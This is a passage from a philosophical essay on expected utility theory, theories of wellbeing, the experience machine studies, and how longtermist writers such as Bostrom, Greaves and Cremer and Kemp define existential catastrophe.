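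Defenders of continuity reply that people who say such things act otherwise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, many people say they wouldn't accept even a tiny chance of death for ten dollars, yet they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Similarly, the sister goes down to the kitchen to make tea, although her father could die while she is there. This is a good reply if her refusal was a claim about probabilities. But she may have meant that she won't bargain with her father's last hours, which she doesn't do by making tea.

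An analyst can share the sister's attitude. To make the precautionary principle exact, some philosophers have defended rules that give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe and use other goods only to break ties. According to the encyclopedia, Bartha and DesRoches gave a version in 2021, and Stefánsson objected that such rules overreact to trivial differences when the thing to avoid comes in degrees, as illness does. Treating the ban on killing innocent people as absolute raises a similar problem, because many ordinary acts carry some tiny chance of killing one.

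Giving up continuity doesn't help a critic who thinks Bostrom gives extinction too much weight. A government that gave it up by giving human survival absolute priority would have to prefer even the slightest reduction in extinction risk to any other benefit, however large. That is more extreme than Bostrom's calculation, in which a large enough benefit can in principle outweigh a reduction in that risk.

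### Regret

Independence is the axiom that people break most famously, and a common explanation is an emotion. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the test in the early 1950s. In one version there are a hundred tickets, and the first choice is between

- $2,400 for certain, and
- a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing.

The second choice is between

- a draw in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and the rest pay nothing, and
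- a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the rest pay nothing.

Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function allows both. After cancelling what the two options share, the first choice implies

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0),

and the second implies the reverse.

One explanation is that people anticipate regret. Somebody who draws the losing ticket after turning down a certain $2,400 will feel dreadful, while somebody who loses in the second choice would probably have lost anyway. Decision theorists can remove the contradiction by treating "nothing, after giving up a certain $2,400" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", with a lower utility.

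So the theory can account for regret by redescribing outcomes. But if theorists may do this whenever someone seems to break an axiom, nobody can ever break one, and the axioms are no longer a standard of rationality. To avoid this, somebody has to decide which feelings are reasonable enough to count. A defender who says that a utility function can include every emotion should therefore admit that the axioms alone don't settle which emotions belong in it. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed changing the theory instead. In her version, winning nothing always has the same value, but a cautious person may give bad outcomes extra weight because of what else the gamble could have yielded.

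### Lives that resist ranking

Suppose a woman has to choose between running the village school where her father taught and joining a research ship. She knows a good deal about both and has no preference. The school then offers her another £300 a year, but she remains just as torn. Her lack of preference was therefore not indifference. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would have decided the matter, since she likes the school with £300 better than the school without it.

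She therefore neither prefers one life to the other nor finds them equally good, which violates completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such incommensurable goods among four major challenges to expected utility theory. An economist who defines preference by what people choose can say that she will reveal hers by boarding the ship or not. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and she hasn't made that judgement. Many of them also deny that reason requires her to make it, provided she could fill the gaps in her ranking without contradicting herself.

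A theorist can represent her with a set of utility functions instead of one. Each function is a way of completing her ranking, and she prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. Suppose two are enough, both with 0 for the same terrible life and 1 for the same wonderful one:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| School | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| School with £300 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
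| Ship | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both functions rank the school with the extra money above the school without it. One function ranks the ship above both versions of the school and the other ranks it below both, so she has no preference between the ship and either version.

The set describes her well, but she still needs a rule for choosing. One popular rule allows any option that no alternative beats on every function, so she may choose either the better-paid school or the ship. A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0.41 for the school with the extra £300 and 0.40 for the ship, so this rule makes the £300 decisive, which she denied it was. But under the first rule, she might give up the better-paid school for the ship and later give up the ship for the school at the old salary, which she thinks is worse than what she started with. She can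 avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down, but then her choice depends on her past as well as her current options.

Analysts who rank futures have the same difficulty comparing outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone can always compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and comparisons between whole civilisations are surely harder. An analyst with a set of utility functions could still conclude that extinction would be terrible, if it were terrible under every function in the set. But Bostrom's stronger suggestion, that the slightest reduction in the probability of extinction may be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain, would require every function to give the future an enormous value. Anyone who finds it hard to compare the value of distant civilisations with that of people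 alive now will have at least one function that does not give the future such a value.

### Choices that change the person choosing

All of this assumes that the woman can tell what her options would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that she can't for some of life's largest decisions. Paul's first example is the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that it's wonderful and that no human could understand, but they are now judging it as vampires. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

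Paul separates two ways an experience can transform someone. It can teach her what something is like when she could not have learned this otherwise, and it can change what she cares about most. Either is a problem for a utility function. If the woman can't know what being a mother would be like for her, she has no basis for assigning it a utility. If motherhood would change her values, it has two utilities, perhaps 0.2 by her current preferences and 0.9 by her later ones. Both sets of preferences may obey every axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers how to represent a set of preferences but not which set she should use.

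A woman deciding whether to have a child could ask parents about their experience or read surveys of their satisfaction. Paul replies that such evidence concerns how things went for other people, and that a woman who let the averages decide would be treating her own future as if it belonged to a stranger. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, stays closer to the orthodox theory in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposing to weigh the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. That requires a common scale and a set of weights, neither of which comes from the axioms, so Pettigrew faces the same problem in combining utilities within one life that Bostrom faces in combining them across many lives.

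Paul's problem is serious for the transhumanist part of Bostrom's programme. A posthuman future might look cold or pointless by present human values but delight its inhabitants. An analyst who calls that future desirable has already decided whose values to judge it by. Someone who only wants to prevent a pandemic in the next decade hardly has to make that choice, because the people she hopes to save already have values.

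### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Some critics object to what the theory leaves out about why people act, rather than to its axioms. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen attacked the assumption that people always pursue their own interest. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay, Sen's example was the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth, who made this assumption "the first principle of Economics". Sen thought a purely economic man would be close to a "social moron".

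Amartya Sen distinguished two ways in which other people can matter to a person. If learning that a prisoner is being tortured makes someone ill, and he helps to feel better, he acts from sympathy. If the knowledge doesn't affect his own welfare, but he thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, he acts from commitment. An economist can fit sympathy into a theory of self-interest by counting other people's happiness as a source of one's own. Commitment doesn't fit, because a person acting from it may choose something he expects will leave him worse off.

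A defender of utility functions can accept all this, since preferences may be for anything. Sen himself wrote in *Rational Fools* that his criticisms didn't depend on the definition of "rational", and that his main target was the assumption that people invariably pursue their self-interest. He also thought that a single ranking of preferences gives too little information about a person. He proposed adding rankings of rankings, which show the preferences a person would like to have. A smoker, for example, may wish he enjoyed cigarettes less.

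His later position is harder to fit into a utility function. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen argued that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals already include the good of others. He has illustrated this with an airline passenger who enjoys the sun at his window but lowers the blind so his neighbour can play a silly computer game. The passenger has no wish to promote the game, and may think his neighbour would be better off without it, but he doesn't think that choice is his to make.

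Critics object that Sen's passenger would have to adopt his neighbour's goal as his own, which seems absurd. The philosophy paper *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016) defends Sen against this objection and argues that someone can accept his account of rationality while keeping the ordinary idea that beliefs and desires explain actions. For instance, if we say that the passenger wants to be considerate, a theorist could give "considerately lowering the blind" a high utility. As with regret, the description fits only because the theorist wrote it after finding out what the passenger did and why.

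A utility function ranks a person's options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that moves a person, not in the welfare he expects from his choice. Two daughters might nurse their fathers, one because she can't bear to be away and the other because she promised. If they made identical choices in every gamble anyone offered them, their utility functions would be the same. But if their fathers told them to go, the first might still stay, while the second might feel released from her promise, and nobody could have predicted that difference from their utility functions.

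### Anderson on ways of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks the omission of reasons is a more fundamental problem. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. They use tools, admire paintings, respect strangers and love their children, and each attitude calls for different conduct. A man who loves his daughter needn't want more daughters, or as much time with her as possible. He may show his love by leaving her alone when she asks him to.

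On Anderson's account, a rational action is one that adequately expresses how a person values somebody or something. She holds that most states of affairs matter only because the people in them do. A utility function ranks states of affairs, so she thinks a theorist is wrong to treat it as the basic account of value. Anderson's account explains the sister's refusal better than continuity did. Bargaining over her father's last hours would treat them as something to trade, and she could object to that even if he were certain to live through the afternoon.

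Decision theorists reply that an outcome can include the character of the act that led to it, so they can list "he lived through the afternoon, and I had bargained with his death" as an outcome and rank it low. Many moral theories can be translated into rankings like this. Anderson could accept the translation and still object that the sister refuses because she loves him, and that her love is also why the outcome ranks low. If so, the utility function may record her choices accurately but still be a poor guide for anyone wondering how to love a dying parent.

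*Identity Commitment and Morality* notes that Sen does not presuppose as close a connection between rationality and morality as Anderson draws. On Sen's view, a person might therefore be rationally committed to an immoral cause. This complicates critics' praise of commitment as the human quality that calculators lack.

### Williams and the drowning wife

Bernard Williams made the best-known objection about motive in his 1976 essay "Persons, Character and Morality". He imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral philosophers would look for a principle that permits him to choose her. Williams thought she might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife. If he was also motivated by the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he would have had "one thought too many".

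Williams aimed this objection at impartial moral theories in general, including Kant's, not only at those that add up welfare. It applies to anyone who thinks people should be moved by the impartial good, but not to the axioms, which the husband obeys if he always puts his wife first. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online guide to utilitarianism, adapts a case from the philosopher Michael Stocker. You visit a friend in hospital, and when he thanks you, you explain that you had calculated you could do the most good by cheering him up, since the soup kitchen already had enough staff.

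The usual answer is that a standard can determine which actions are right without people having to think about it whenever they act. A doctor can judge a diet by its effect on blood pressure without wanting her patients to think about blood pressure at every meal. R. M. Hare developed this answer in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he divided moral thought into two levels. In everyday life, people should follow firm habits and feelings, such as loyalty to friends. When they have time to reflect, or when the habits conflict, they should think critically about which habits do the most good. On Hare's view, a husband should dive in to save his drowning wife without pausing to justify it, because people with strong family affections generally do more good than people who stop to weigh their options.

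Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) takes the answer further. It describes John, who seems a model husband but explains his kindness to his wife Anne by saying that he is well placed to know what she needs, and that people should help where they can do most good. Anne would have reason to feel hurt. Railton contrasts John with Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her, and also believes that marriages like theirs make the world better. Railton calls Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan doesn't act in order to maximise the good, but he "would seek to lead a different sort of life" if he thought his own morally indefensible.

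Hare and Railton ask for slightly different things. A person who follows a rule of thumb because it works can still want only the greatest good, but Juan also wants his wife's happiness for its own sake, and this will sometimes lead him away from what is best. Railton considers a trip Juan might make to comfort her when the fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton accepts that the trip may be wrong by a consequentialist standard. But a man who could easily stay away from his wife might do less good over his whole life, so the best character to have may sometimes lead to the wrong act.

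Juan acts out of love for his wife, but the reasons he accepts in theory are about the general good. Stocker had already criticized this kind of split in 1976, calling it "schizophrenia", and thought that a good life would bring motives and reasons together. If Juan's love is the right reason to comfort his wife, a moral theory should count it as a reason, not just as a useful motive.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, add that the difficulty extends beyond motives, because the conditions under which someone would end a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is. A man might enjoy every lunch with a colleague, but if he would drop her once she stopped being useful to his career, she would be right to think that they were never friends. Juan would end his marriage if he believed the world would be better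 for it. In his defence, every relationship has conditions, and most people would think well of a wife who left her husband on discovering that he was a murderer. But she would be leaving because of what he had done, whereas Juan might leave a blameless wife because of events elsewhere.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a utilitarian, tries to close the gap that Stocker described. According to *The Alienation Objection*, he holds that overall wellbeing matters only because each person does, and that talk of the general good is shorthand for an enormous number of concerns about particular people. Someone who visits her friend to cheer him up is therefore acting on the correct moral reason. This works well for friends and for living strangers, whom she could in principle come to know, but less well for the 10^16 lives in Bostrom's estimate, because if humanity dies out, no particular people will ever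 exist for her concern to have been about.

Institutions can ignore much of this. An official who decides how many ventilators to buy has no particular patient in mind, and people would be alarmed if she favoured her cousins. Bostrom, too, recommends maxipok only to people acting from impersonal concern, which excludes a man pulling his wife out of the water. The objection applies again to someone who makes preventing extinction her life's work and starts to judge the rest of her life by how much it helps. *The Alienation Objection* recommends that utilitarians keep their friends, partly because giving them up would risk severe depression, which is bad for a "high impact life". Her friends would probably find this the wrong kind of reason, and the chapter concedes that some readers will too.

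## Where emotion, love and achievement enter theories of wellbeing

Someone who keeps her friends only because loneliness would make her less productive values friendship as a means. Whether friendship is also good for her in itself depends on what wellbeing is, meaning what makes a life good for the person living it. Nick Bostrom's calculation leaves that open, since the value of each future life could come from pleasure, friendship, discovery or some mixture. So whether his total leaves out love depends on the theory of wellbeing used to value those lives.

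The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the main theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. An invented case helps to compare them. Ruth lived with her husband for forty years, spent ten of them writing a history of their town, and knows a lot about moths. Her husband has just died, and she is grieving.

### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how intense it is and how long it lasts. On this view, feelings are the only things that count for their own sake. Ruth's marriage, her book and her moths have been good for her because of the pleasure they gave her. Her grief makes her life worse in the way a toothache would. If a pill could end it tonight without side effects, a hedonist would have to say she'd be better off taking it.

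A hedonist can still advise people to love others for their own sake. People who are always trying to maximise their pleasure can't lose themselves in a book or a game, so they probably enjoy life less than people who think such activities are worthwhile in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the paradox of hedonism. The hedonist's advice resembles R. M. Hare's defence of loyalty to friends, but it recommends a belief about love that hedonism implies is false.

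Bentham's way of measuring pleasure, by intensity and duration, also implies that a faint pleasure can outweigh a fulfilling human life if it lasts long enough. Imagine a soul that can choose between eighty years of such a life and the life of an oyster, which feels a faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If the human life is worth 80 units and the oyster gets a thousandth of a unit a year, the oyster is ahead after 80,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill agreed, and added quality to Bentham's two measures. He thought the pleasure of reading Shakespeare was, by its nature, worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. But if its nobility makes it better, as Mill sometimes suggested, then something other than pleasantness seems to count for its own sake, and it is hard to see why he remained a hedonist.

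### The experience machine

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, devised the best-known objection to hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that gives people any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. Once plugged in, they don't know that a machine is producing the experience. In his 1989 version, the choice to plug in is for life, and everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs to stay out to help others. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake. If he was right, wellbeing depends on more than how life feels from the inside.

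Most people who hear about the experience machine say they would refuse to plug in. Their refusal doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for them, just as the popularity of money doesn't prove that everyone ought to care about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about reality because it is valuable. The argument fails if something else better explains why they refuse.

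One candidate is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. To test it, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, turned the story round. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and to say whether they would unplug. He divided them into three groups of 24:

- He told one group that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 3 of the 24 chose to unplug.
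- He told another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half chose to unplug.
- He told the third nothing about their real lives, and 13 chose to unplug.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13 per cent from the prison version, which makes the change look larger than it was. Someone could value reality highly and still not want to live in prison. The Monaco result is better evidence for De Brigard, because half of that group rejected reality even though they would have been rich.

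In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) used larger samples and tried to remove the biases one at a time. He surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students, giving each student one of seven scenarios. In Nozick's original scenario, 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) preferred reality. Rewriting it to remove distractions lowered that figure by 16 percentage points. Asking students to choose for a stranger lowered it by another 12, and adding that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine lowered it by 12 more. With all three changes, 55 per cent of students thought the stranger should choose the machine.

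The distractions matter because many students had not accepted the terms of the story. About a third of those who refused the machine in Nozick's version gave reasons he had ruled out, such as a worry that it might break down. Some mentioned their responsibilities to others. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46 per cent imagined the case incorrectly in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people. One philosopher wrote that he or she couldn't ignore "my husband and son".

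Weijers concluded that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience counts. De Brigard has gone further, titling his latest chapter on the subject *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

But perhaps the people who refused to enter the machine were thinking more about their families than about reality. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a set of conference slides, Weijers describes two surveys of Americans recruited online. In both, the machine would supply enhanced versions of a user's favourite people, and participants were told to ignore how their choice would affect others. In the first survey, 58 per cent of 140 people thought it best for themselves to stay out. The second added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, where nobody could reach them, and only 32 per cent of 101 people wanted to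 stay out.

This result is awkward for Nozick, since reality lost much of its appeal without the people in it. It doesn't clearly help the hedonist either, because the machine offered the experience of love in both surveys, and many people seem to have refused the machine only while they could still have real love. A hedonist can reply that living in reality without family or friends would be lonely, so people who chose the machine were avoiding pain. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

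Other philosophers ask people to compare two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one in a machine. Over 90 per cent of the participants in a 2017 study by Richard Rowland favoured the real one, but he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call the general difficulty with such comparisons the freebie problem. If choosing real love means giving up no pleasure, even somebody who strongly suspects that only pleasure counts may as well choose it, in case real love counts too.

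### Desire theories

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Ruth wanted a husband who loved her, which is different from wanting to feel loved. If he had been pretending for forty years, her life would have gone worse than she thought, even if she never found out. So a desire theorist can explain why most people should refuse Nozick's machine. The theory is less able to explain why the minority who would like to plug in should refuse, because by their own desires they would be better off inside. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) questions the usual view that the machine is a problem only for hedonists.

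On this theory, love, knowledge and achievement are good for Ruth because she wants them. She may want them for their own sake, but a hermit who wants none of them loses nothing by going without. The same is true of emotions. If Ruth wants to mourn her husband, a pill that ended her grief would deprive her of something good for her, even though it would make her feel better.

Economists adopted desire theories largely because choices are easier to observe than pleasures. But people also choose things that don't improve their own lives. Amartya Sen gives the example of a person who is ready to act against torture because he thinks it is wrong, even though knowing about it doesn't make him feel worse off. Anyone who treats a utility function as a measure of wellbeing has to count that person's sacrifice as a benefit to him.

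Counting desires also goes wrong in a case from Derek Parfit. Suppose someone could start taking a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with a free supply for life. She would satisfy one more desire every day, yet she has no reason to start. A desire theorist can avoid this problem by giving priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole, such as a wish not to be an addict. But some people know too little to have sensible desires of that kind. A monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may want to stay because he can't picture anything else. The usual remedy is to count what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

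John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows the facts and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. According to the informed-desire theory, counting grass is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept this, while others agree with Aristotle that people desire things because they think them good. An author, for example, wants to write a great novel because she thinks it worth writing, and would be puzzled to hear that her desire is what makes it worth writing.

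### Objective lists and hybrids

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists usually include friendship and knowledge. Ruth's marriage and her understanding of moths can therefore be good for her in themselves, and so can her book, if achievement is on the list. Some lists also include emotion. The psychologist Martin Seligman's consists of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Grief is painful, but a list theorist can treat it as part of loving someone who has died, so a life with grief may be better than a life without anyone to grieve for.

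Philosophers disagree about what earns something a place on the list. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka say that it develops human nature, and others that it meets a basic need. T. M. Scanlon thought that personal relations and success in one's rational aims are part of wellbeing, but that no theory would ever explain what they have in common or how to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people do compare such goods, for example when they consider a well-paid job far from their family. But deciding to turn down a job is easier than putting a number on the value of a marriage, and anyone who adds up the value of many lives needs such numbers.

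A common complaint about list theories is that they are elitist. A man who dislikes company may resent hearing that friendship would improve his life. Hybrid theories address this complaint by requiring that whatever benefits a person be both worthwhile and wanted or enjoyed by them. On these theories, Ruth's book would have done nothing for her if she had hated every day she spent on it, and the mathematician is missing something because her enthusiasm has no worthwhile object. Love fits these theories well because it involves both a real person and a feeling about that person.

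Stephen Darwall makes love, in the sense of caring about someone, part of what wellbeing means. He suggests that something is good for a person if one ought to want it for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. This leaves open which things are good for her.

### Haybron's emotional states

The philosopher Daniel Haybron gives emotion a larger role than hedonists do. In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), he argues that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, not the sum of her pleasures. Eating a biscuit is pleasant but makes hardly anyone happier, while a background anxiety that someone barely notices can make her unhappy for years. On his account, a happy person is at ease, absorbed in what she does, and inclined to be cheerful. Inclinations matter as well as feelings, so a woman who would despair at any small setback is not very happy, even while she is laughing.

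To get from this account of happiness to one of wellbeing, Haybron argues that people live well partly by fulfilling their own nature, and that their emotional nature is a central part of who they are. Happiness is therefore good for its own sake when it is authentic, meaning that it is the person's own response to the life she leads. Love and achievement enter the theory mainly as things she responds to. If Ruth took a pill that made her calm and cheerful the day after the funeral, a hedonist would see a clear gain, but Haybron could object that the cheerfulness had little to do with her or her life.

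### Two invented futures

The choice of theory can reverse the ranking of whole futures. In an invented example, Future X contains 10 billion people whom a drug keeps contented all their lives, and Future Y contains 5 billion people who have projects, fall in love and grieve. A hedonist might score each life at 9 in X and 7 in Y, while a list theorist might score them at 2 and 8.

| | People | Each life, hedonism | Total, hedonism | Each life, list | Total, list |
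|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future X | 10 billion | 9 | 90 billion | 2 | 20 billion |
| Future Y | 5 billion | 7 | 35 billion | 8 | 40 billion |

The hedonist and the list theorist multiply and add in the same way, but the hedonist prefers X and the list theorist prefers Y. So a person who adds up wellbeing need not leave out love or achievement, because her total includes whatever is on her list.

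A desire theorist would first have to ask what the drug does to people's desires. If people in X have everything they want, while people in Y want many things they never get, X might be better on this theory too.

X also differs from Nozick's machine because the people in it need not have false beliefs about the world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in a 2018 study, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a pill does not change people's perceptions but makes their feelings inappropriate to their situation. Somebody might therefore dislike X because its people would feel contented at a funeral, without thinking those people were out of touch with reality.

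The list theorist prefers Y only while the population of X is small enough. If it rose to 25 billion, X's total on the list would be 50 billion, and she would have to prefer X. Bostrom's larger estimates involve far greater differences in population. Putting love on the list ensures that it counts, but enough lives without love will still outweigh it as long as each of those lives is worth something.

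### Whether the goods in a life add up

One reply is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued this in *Principia Ethica* (1903) and called such wholes organic. He thought that being conscious is worth little by itself, as is a beautiful object that nobody sees, but that someone's enjoyment of a beautiful object is worth a great deal.

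Moore's principle could explain why grief may be worth having. If the death of Ruth's husband makes her life worse by 10 units and her grief makes it worse by another 5, simple addition implies that feeling nothing would be better. But many people would think that a loving marriage followed by indifference was a worse whole than one followed by grief.

David Velleman made a related point about time in "Well-Being and Time" (1991). If one life has four stages that score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for wellbeing, and another has stages that score 8, 6, 4 and 2, both add up to 20, but many people would prefer the life that improves. Velleman thought this was because later events can change the significance of earlier ones. A couple's bad years might be wasted if they divorce and each finds happiness with someone else, but not if those years teach them how to live together. A hedonist may suspect that people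 are imagining extra pleasure in the improving life, such as the pleasure of looking forward. It is hard to imagine the two lives without that difference, so the example isn't decisive.

Someone who adds up lives can accept both Moore's point and Velleman's. She scores each life as a whole, giving credit for its shape and for the grief that belongs in it, and then adds the scores. Her total could be wrong only if people's lives also combine in ways that addition misses. Friendship need not be such a case, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one friend's wellbeing can depend on the other's without including it. If it did include it, as Aristotle's description of a friend as "another self" may suggest, adding would count the same wellbeing twice.

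In "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life" (1986), Parfit compared a century of ecstasy with an endless life that had nothing bad in it, but whose only good things were muzak and potatoes. He thought that no amount of the second life would be as good for him as the first. He considered applying the same idea to populations, so that losing the best things in life, such as the best music and the closest relationships, would be a change for the worse even if it brought people a greater sum of benefits. On that view, no number of contented people living without these things could make up for their loss.

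This view prevents large numbers of lesser goods from outweighing love, but it violates the continuity axiom, as does the daughter who won't take the smallest risk of missing her father's death. It is also hard to say where to draw the line. In a long series of goods that runs from the greatest music to muzak, each could be only slightly worse than the one before. If no amount of muzak can match the greatest music, then somewhere in the series there must be a good that no amount of the next, almost equally good one can match. Otherwise, each good is outweighed by enough of the next, and enough muzak outweighs the greatest music. People who find such a sharp break between similar goods absurd will go back to adding up the value of all goods.

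### Whimpers and the complexity of value

Some of the field's best-known texts warn against futures similar to X. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A whimper is a future in which an advanced civilisation arises, but the things people value gradually disappear or survive only to a tiny degree. Competition could cause a whimper if the minds that spread fastest devote nothing to love or play and eventually crowd out all the others. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he imagined a society full of intricate and highly intelligent structures but with nobody whose welfare mattered.

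This is good evidence against the charge that Bostrom cares only about intelligence or output, since such a society would have plenty of both. But it doesn't show that he would count X as a whimper. A hedonist who read his definition would think that X had preserved what people value, and more of it than Y.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, is a clearer counterexample to the criticism that everyone in the field equates value with pleasant experience. He argues that human values are too complex for any short formula to capture, and that leaving out even one could ruin the future. In "Value Is Fragile" (2009), he gives the example of a powerful machine that has every human value except boredom, and so might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. In an earlier essay, he recalls a futurist predicting that pills would replace the joy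 of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them, because he wanted to make real discoveries as well as enjoy them.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, are more willing to argue from a simple theory. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they begin with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, and then ask how much of their case holds without it. They concede that preventing extinction matters less if there is nothing good about creating happy people, but reply that people could still improve the very long run by making a better lasting future more likely than a worse one. Their starting point doesn't require hedonism, since a list theorist can be a total utilitarian. But anyone who acts on their reply must know which lasting futures are better, and X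 and Y show that this can depend on the theory of wellbeing.

### Definitions of catastrophe

The same dependence affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. She tentatively favours a refined version of Ord and Cotton-Barratt's definition, the loss of a large fraction of expected value. She measures that fraction against what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and suggests 90 per cent as a "large fraction", though she thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

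Greaves also discusses a term for the opposite of a catastrophe. An "existential eucatastrophe" is an event that adds at least about as much expected value as the future already had. Suppose humanity is certain to reach Y, and then somebody invents the drug, which makes X certain instead. On hedonism, the drug raises the value of the future from 35 to 90 billion, so it is a eucatastrophe. On the list, it lowers the value by exactly half, from 40 to 20 billion. If each life in X scored 1 instead of 2, the loss would be 75 per cent, and the drug would be an existential catastrophe by the lower threshold.

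Greaves writes that it is controversial whether premature extinction would be bad at all, and that the answer depends partly on whether new happy lives add value and how much weight suffering deserves. She also allows that a large enough loss of some value other than wellbeing could in principle count as a catastrophe, which is compatible with the view of some philosophers that meaning matters separately from wellbeing.

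In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that such abstract definitions can hide values while seeming neutral. They prefer Bostrom's openness about his transhumanism because it lets readers see the commitment and reject it. If a definition refers only to "value" or "potential", researchers may supply their own ideals without noticing. Their example is Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They say Ord doesn't explain why farming or cities should bring humanity closer to its potential, which might not be obvious to someone who cares most about freedom or equality.

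A defender could answer that there would be far fewer people without farming. Greaves reasons similarly when she describes non-extinction catastrophes as mostly cases in which total welfare falls massively. But that answer relies on adding up lives, so it supports Cremer and Kemp's claim that the word "potential" involved a moral assumption.

Cremer and Kemp's complaint about love is weaker. They write that techno-utopian futures consist of pleasurable and often virtual experiences, in which love, purpose, virtue and justice "do not play a central role". Bostrom's "whimpers" and Yudkowsky's essays are evidence that this misdescribes what the field's authors value. Cremer and Kemp also grant that a total utilitarian can understand wellbeing in terms of pleasure, desire or an objective list.

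Some researchers recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of different futures. This would work well for asteroids, since calculating an orbit doesn't require choosing between hedonism and an objective-list theory of wellbeing. Greaves doubts that replacing evaluative words with descriptive ones removes the value judgments. A researcher who describes a catastrophe as a permanent fall in population, for example, has chosen that description based on her own beliefs about what matters.

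Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then spend as long as necessary on the Long Reflection, a patient collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell whether they are safe until they know which futures to avoid. Almost everyone would want to avoid a nuclear winter, as they acknowledge, so much of the work could go ahead without that discussion. But a government deciding whether to license the drug in Future X could not leave the question to the Long Reflection, because by then the drug might already have made everyone taking part content.

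## Meaning, attachment and the reasons to want humanity to survive

The drug in Future X keeps people contented whatever they do. A man who took it might spend forty years sorting bottle tops by colour and never feel that anything was missing. Somebody who pities him may think his life lacks meaning, which many philosophers distinguish from happiness. Some philosophers argue that people want humanity to survive because of what gives their own lives meaning, not because they want a larger total of wellbeing.

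### Loving what is worth loving

The philosopher Susan Wolf set out a leading account of meaning in her Princeton lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2007). She begins with things people do for love. She visits her brother in hospital, and she stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume. She doesn't expect to be better off for it, and she doesn't think duty or the good of the world requires it. People can have similar "reasons of love" to practise the cello or weed a garden. Philosophers usually explain action by self-interest, or by self-interest and duty together, and Wolf thinks these explanations leave out the reasons that make life worth living.

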